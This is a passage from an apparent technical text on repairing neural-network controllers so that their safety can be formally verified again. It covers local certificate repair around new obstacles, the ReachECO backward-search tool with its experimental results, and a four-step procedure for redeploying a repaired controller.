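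If the box sticks out two units, subtracting 2 isn't enough, because the controller may hold its speed at (10, 3). The resulting state, (7, 3), is outside the new invariant, which requires a distance of 8 at speed 3. The controller must therefore also change to brake at (10, 3), but only there.

Lv and colleagues automate such changes. They draw a box-shaped region around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the region, they go through up to three stages:

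1. Copy an existing certificate into the region and adjust only its last layer. With the controller fixed, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.
2. If no choice of these weights works, adjust the local controller as well.
3. If that fails, train a new controller and certificate for the region alone.

For the first two stages, conditions on a grid of states, with margins from Lipschitz constants, ensure that the new certificate is valid throughout the region. The method then verifies transitions across the region's edge. A run that enters must arrive where the new certificate is nonnegative, and a run that leaves must arrive where the old one is nonnegative. The test is stricter than this and compares the lowest possible value after the crossing with a fraction of the highest possible value before it. Without verifying these transitions, two valid local proofs might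 not combine into a proof for the whole system.

The repair succeeded for all five new obstacles on each of four benchmarks. In the cases reported in detail, repairing for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 15.5 minutes. Most later repairs took between 11 and 86 seconds because they could reuse an already repaired certificate. Retraining everything finished within the two-hour limit only for the first obstacle on three of the benchmarks. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times therefore covers only those three cases, which had speed-ups of about 3, 22 and 26. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers had lost 16.2% of their reward on average.

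Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield over 200 runs. On their first benchmark with one new obstacle, the shield intervened 622 times and used 270 seconds of computing time, while the one-time repair took 68 seconds. At these rates, the shield uses more computing time than the repair after about 50 runs on the first benchmark and about 100 on the second. With three obstacles, the repaired systems succeeded in every run on both benchmarks, and the shielded ones succeeded in 97% and 99% of runs.

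A moving machine can't wait 50 seconds for a repair, let alone 15 minutes. It needs a shield or a fallback that already takes the new obstacle into account, or it has to stop. Repair therefore suits permanent changes such as a new shelf in a warehouse, while a shield is better for avoiding a person who walks past. The repair times also exclude detecting the obstacle, and the proof covers only the obstacle's reported shape and position.

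### Tracing a violation back to its cause

The action that causes a crash may come several steps before it. When the flawed network holds its speed at (7, 3), the vehicle hits the wall three steps later, but after the first step, braking can no longer prevent the crash. A repair therefore has to trace the crash back to (7, 3).

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this backward search in a tool called ReachECO. It works with controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one fixed action in each. The tool computes, step by step, all the states the system might reach. If some of them could become unsafe, it goes back one step at a time until it finds other actions that avoid this. It also records states from which no action can prevent a failure.

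Repairs for different failures can conflict by requiring different actions in the same cell. A solver therefore looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the requirements found so far and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, the tool goes further back to earlier steps. After each change, it resumes verification from the earliest step the change could have affected.

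If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no run from the initial states can become unsafe within the chosen number of steps. If the set of reachable states stops growing, it is an inductive invariant and the guarantee holds for unlimited time. The tool always finishes, but it may return "unknown", for example because its bounds on the reachable states are too loose.

In an experiment with a car following another at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Repair took 19 seconds on average when the tool was given only the unsafe states, with full braking as the sole alternative action. When it was also given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, repair took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour. Retraining the same controllers on their failures until they passed verification took 25 seconds and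 changed 97% of their behaviour. The repairs raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

A second car experiment shows how repairing a controller to pass tests differs from repairing it so that it can be proved safe. The original controller had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. Kresse and colleagues note that the violation may have been a rare real failure or a result of loose bounds. If loose bounds were the cause, the repair changed actions that were already safe, a minor drawback given that the controller could then be verified.

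The main limitations are that these systems have few state variables and that the controllers must consist of cells. An ordinary neural network would first have to be converted into such a controller, and the proof would cover only the converted version. Kresse and colleagues also warn that the backward search can require a lot of computation if the cause lies many steps before the failure.

### After a repair

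The fallback should stay in charge, or the machine should stand still, until the repaired system has gone through four steps:

1. **Freeze.** Fix and hash the same files as for an independent proof check, and the shield's settings as well. Any later change, including a new threshold, starts the process again.
2. **Prove again.** First check the stored counterexamples, which takes little time and may show at once that the repair failed. Then repeat every proof that involves something the repair changed. If only the network changed, the fallback's invariant remains valid, but proofs about the network do not. If the repair corrected the model or added an obstacle, the fallback and the shield need new proofs too.
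3. **Test on fresh data.** Use new runs, not those that revealed the fault, and include the situation that caused the alarm, in a separate test if it is rare. Any earlier repair that failed such a test counts as an attempt and raises the bound.
4. **Redeploy.** Confirm that the machine has loaded the frozen files, and keep the shield and the monitors active. If the proof in step 2 remained undecided, the network should operate only behind a shield whose own proof is complete.
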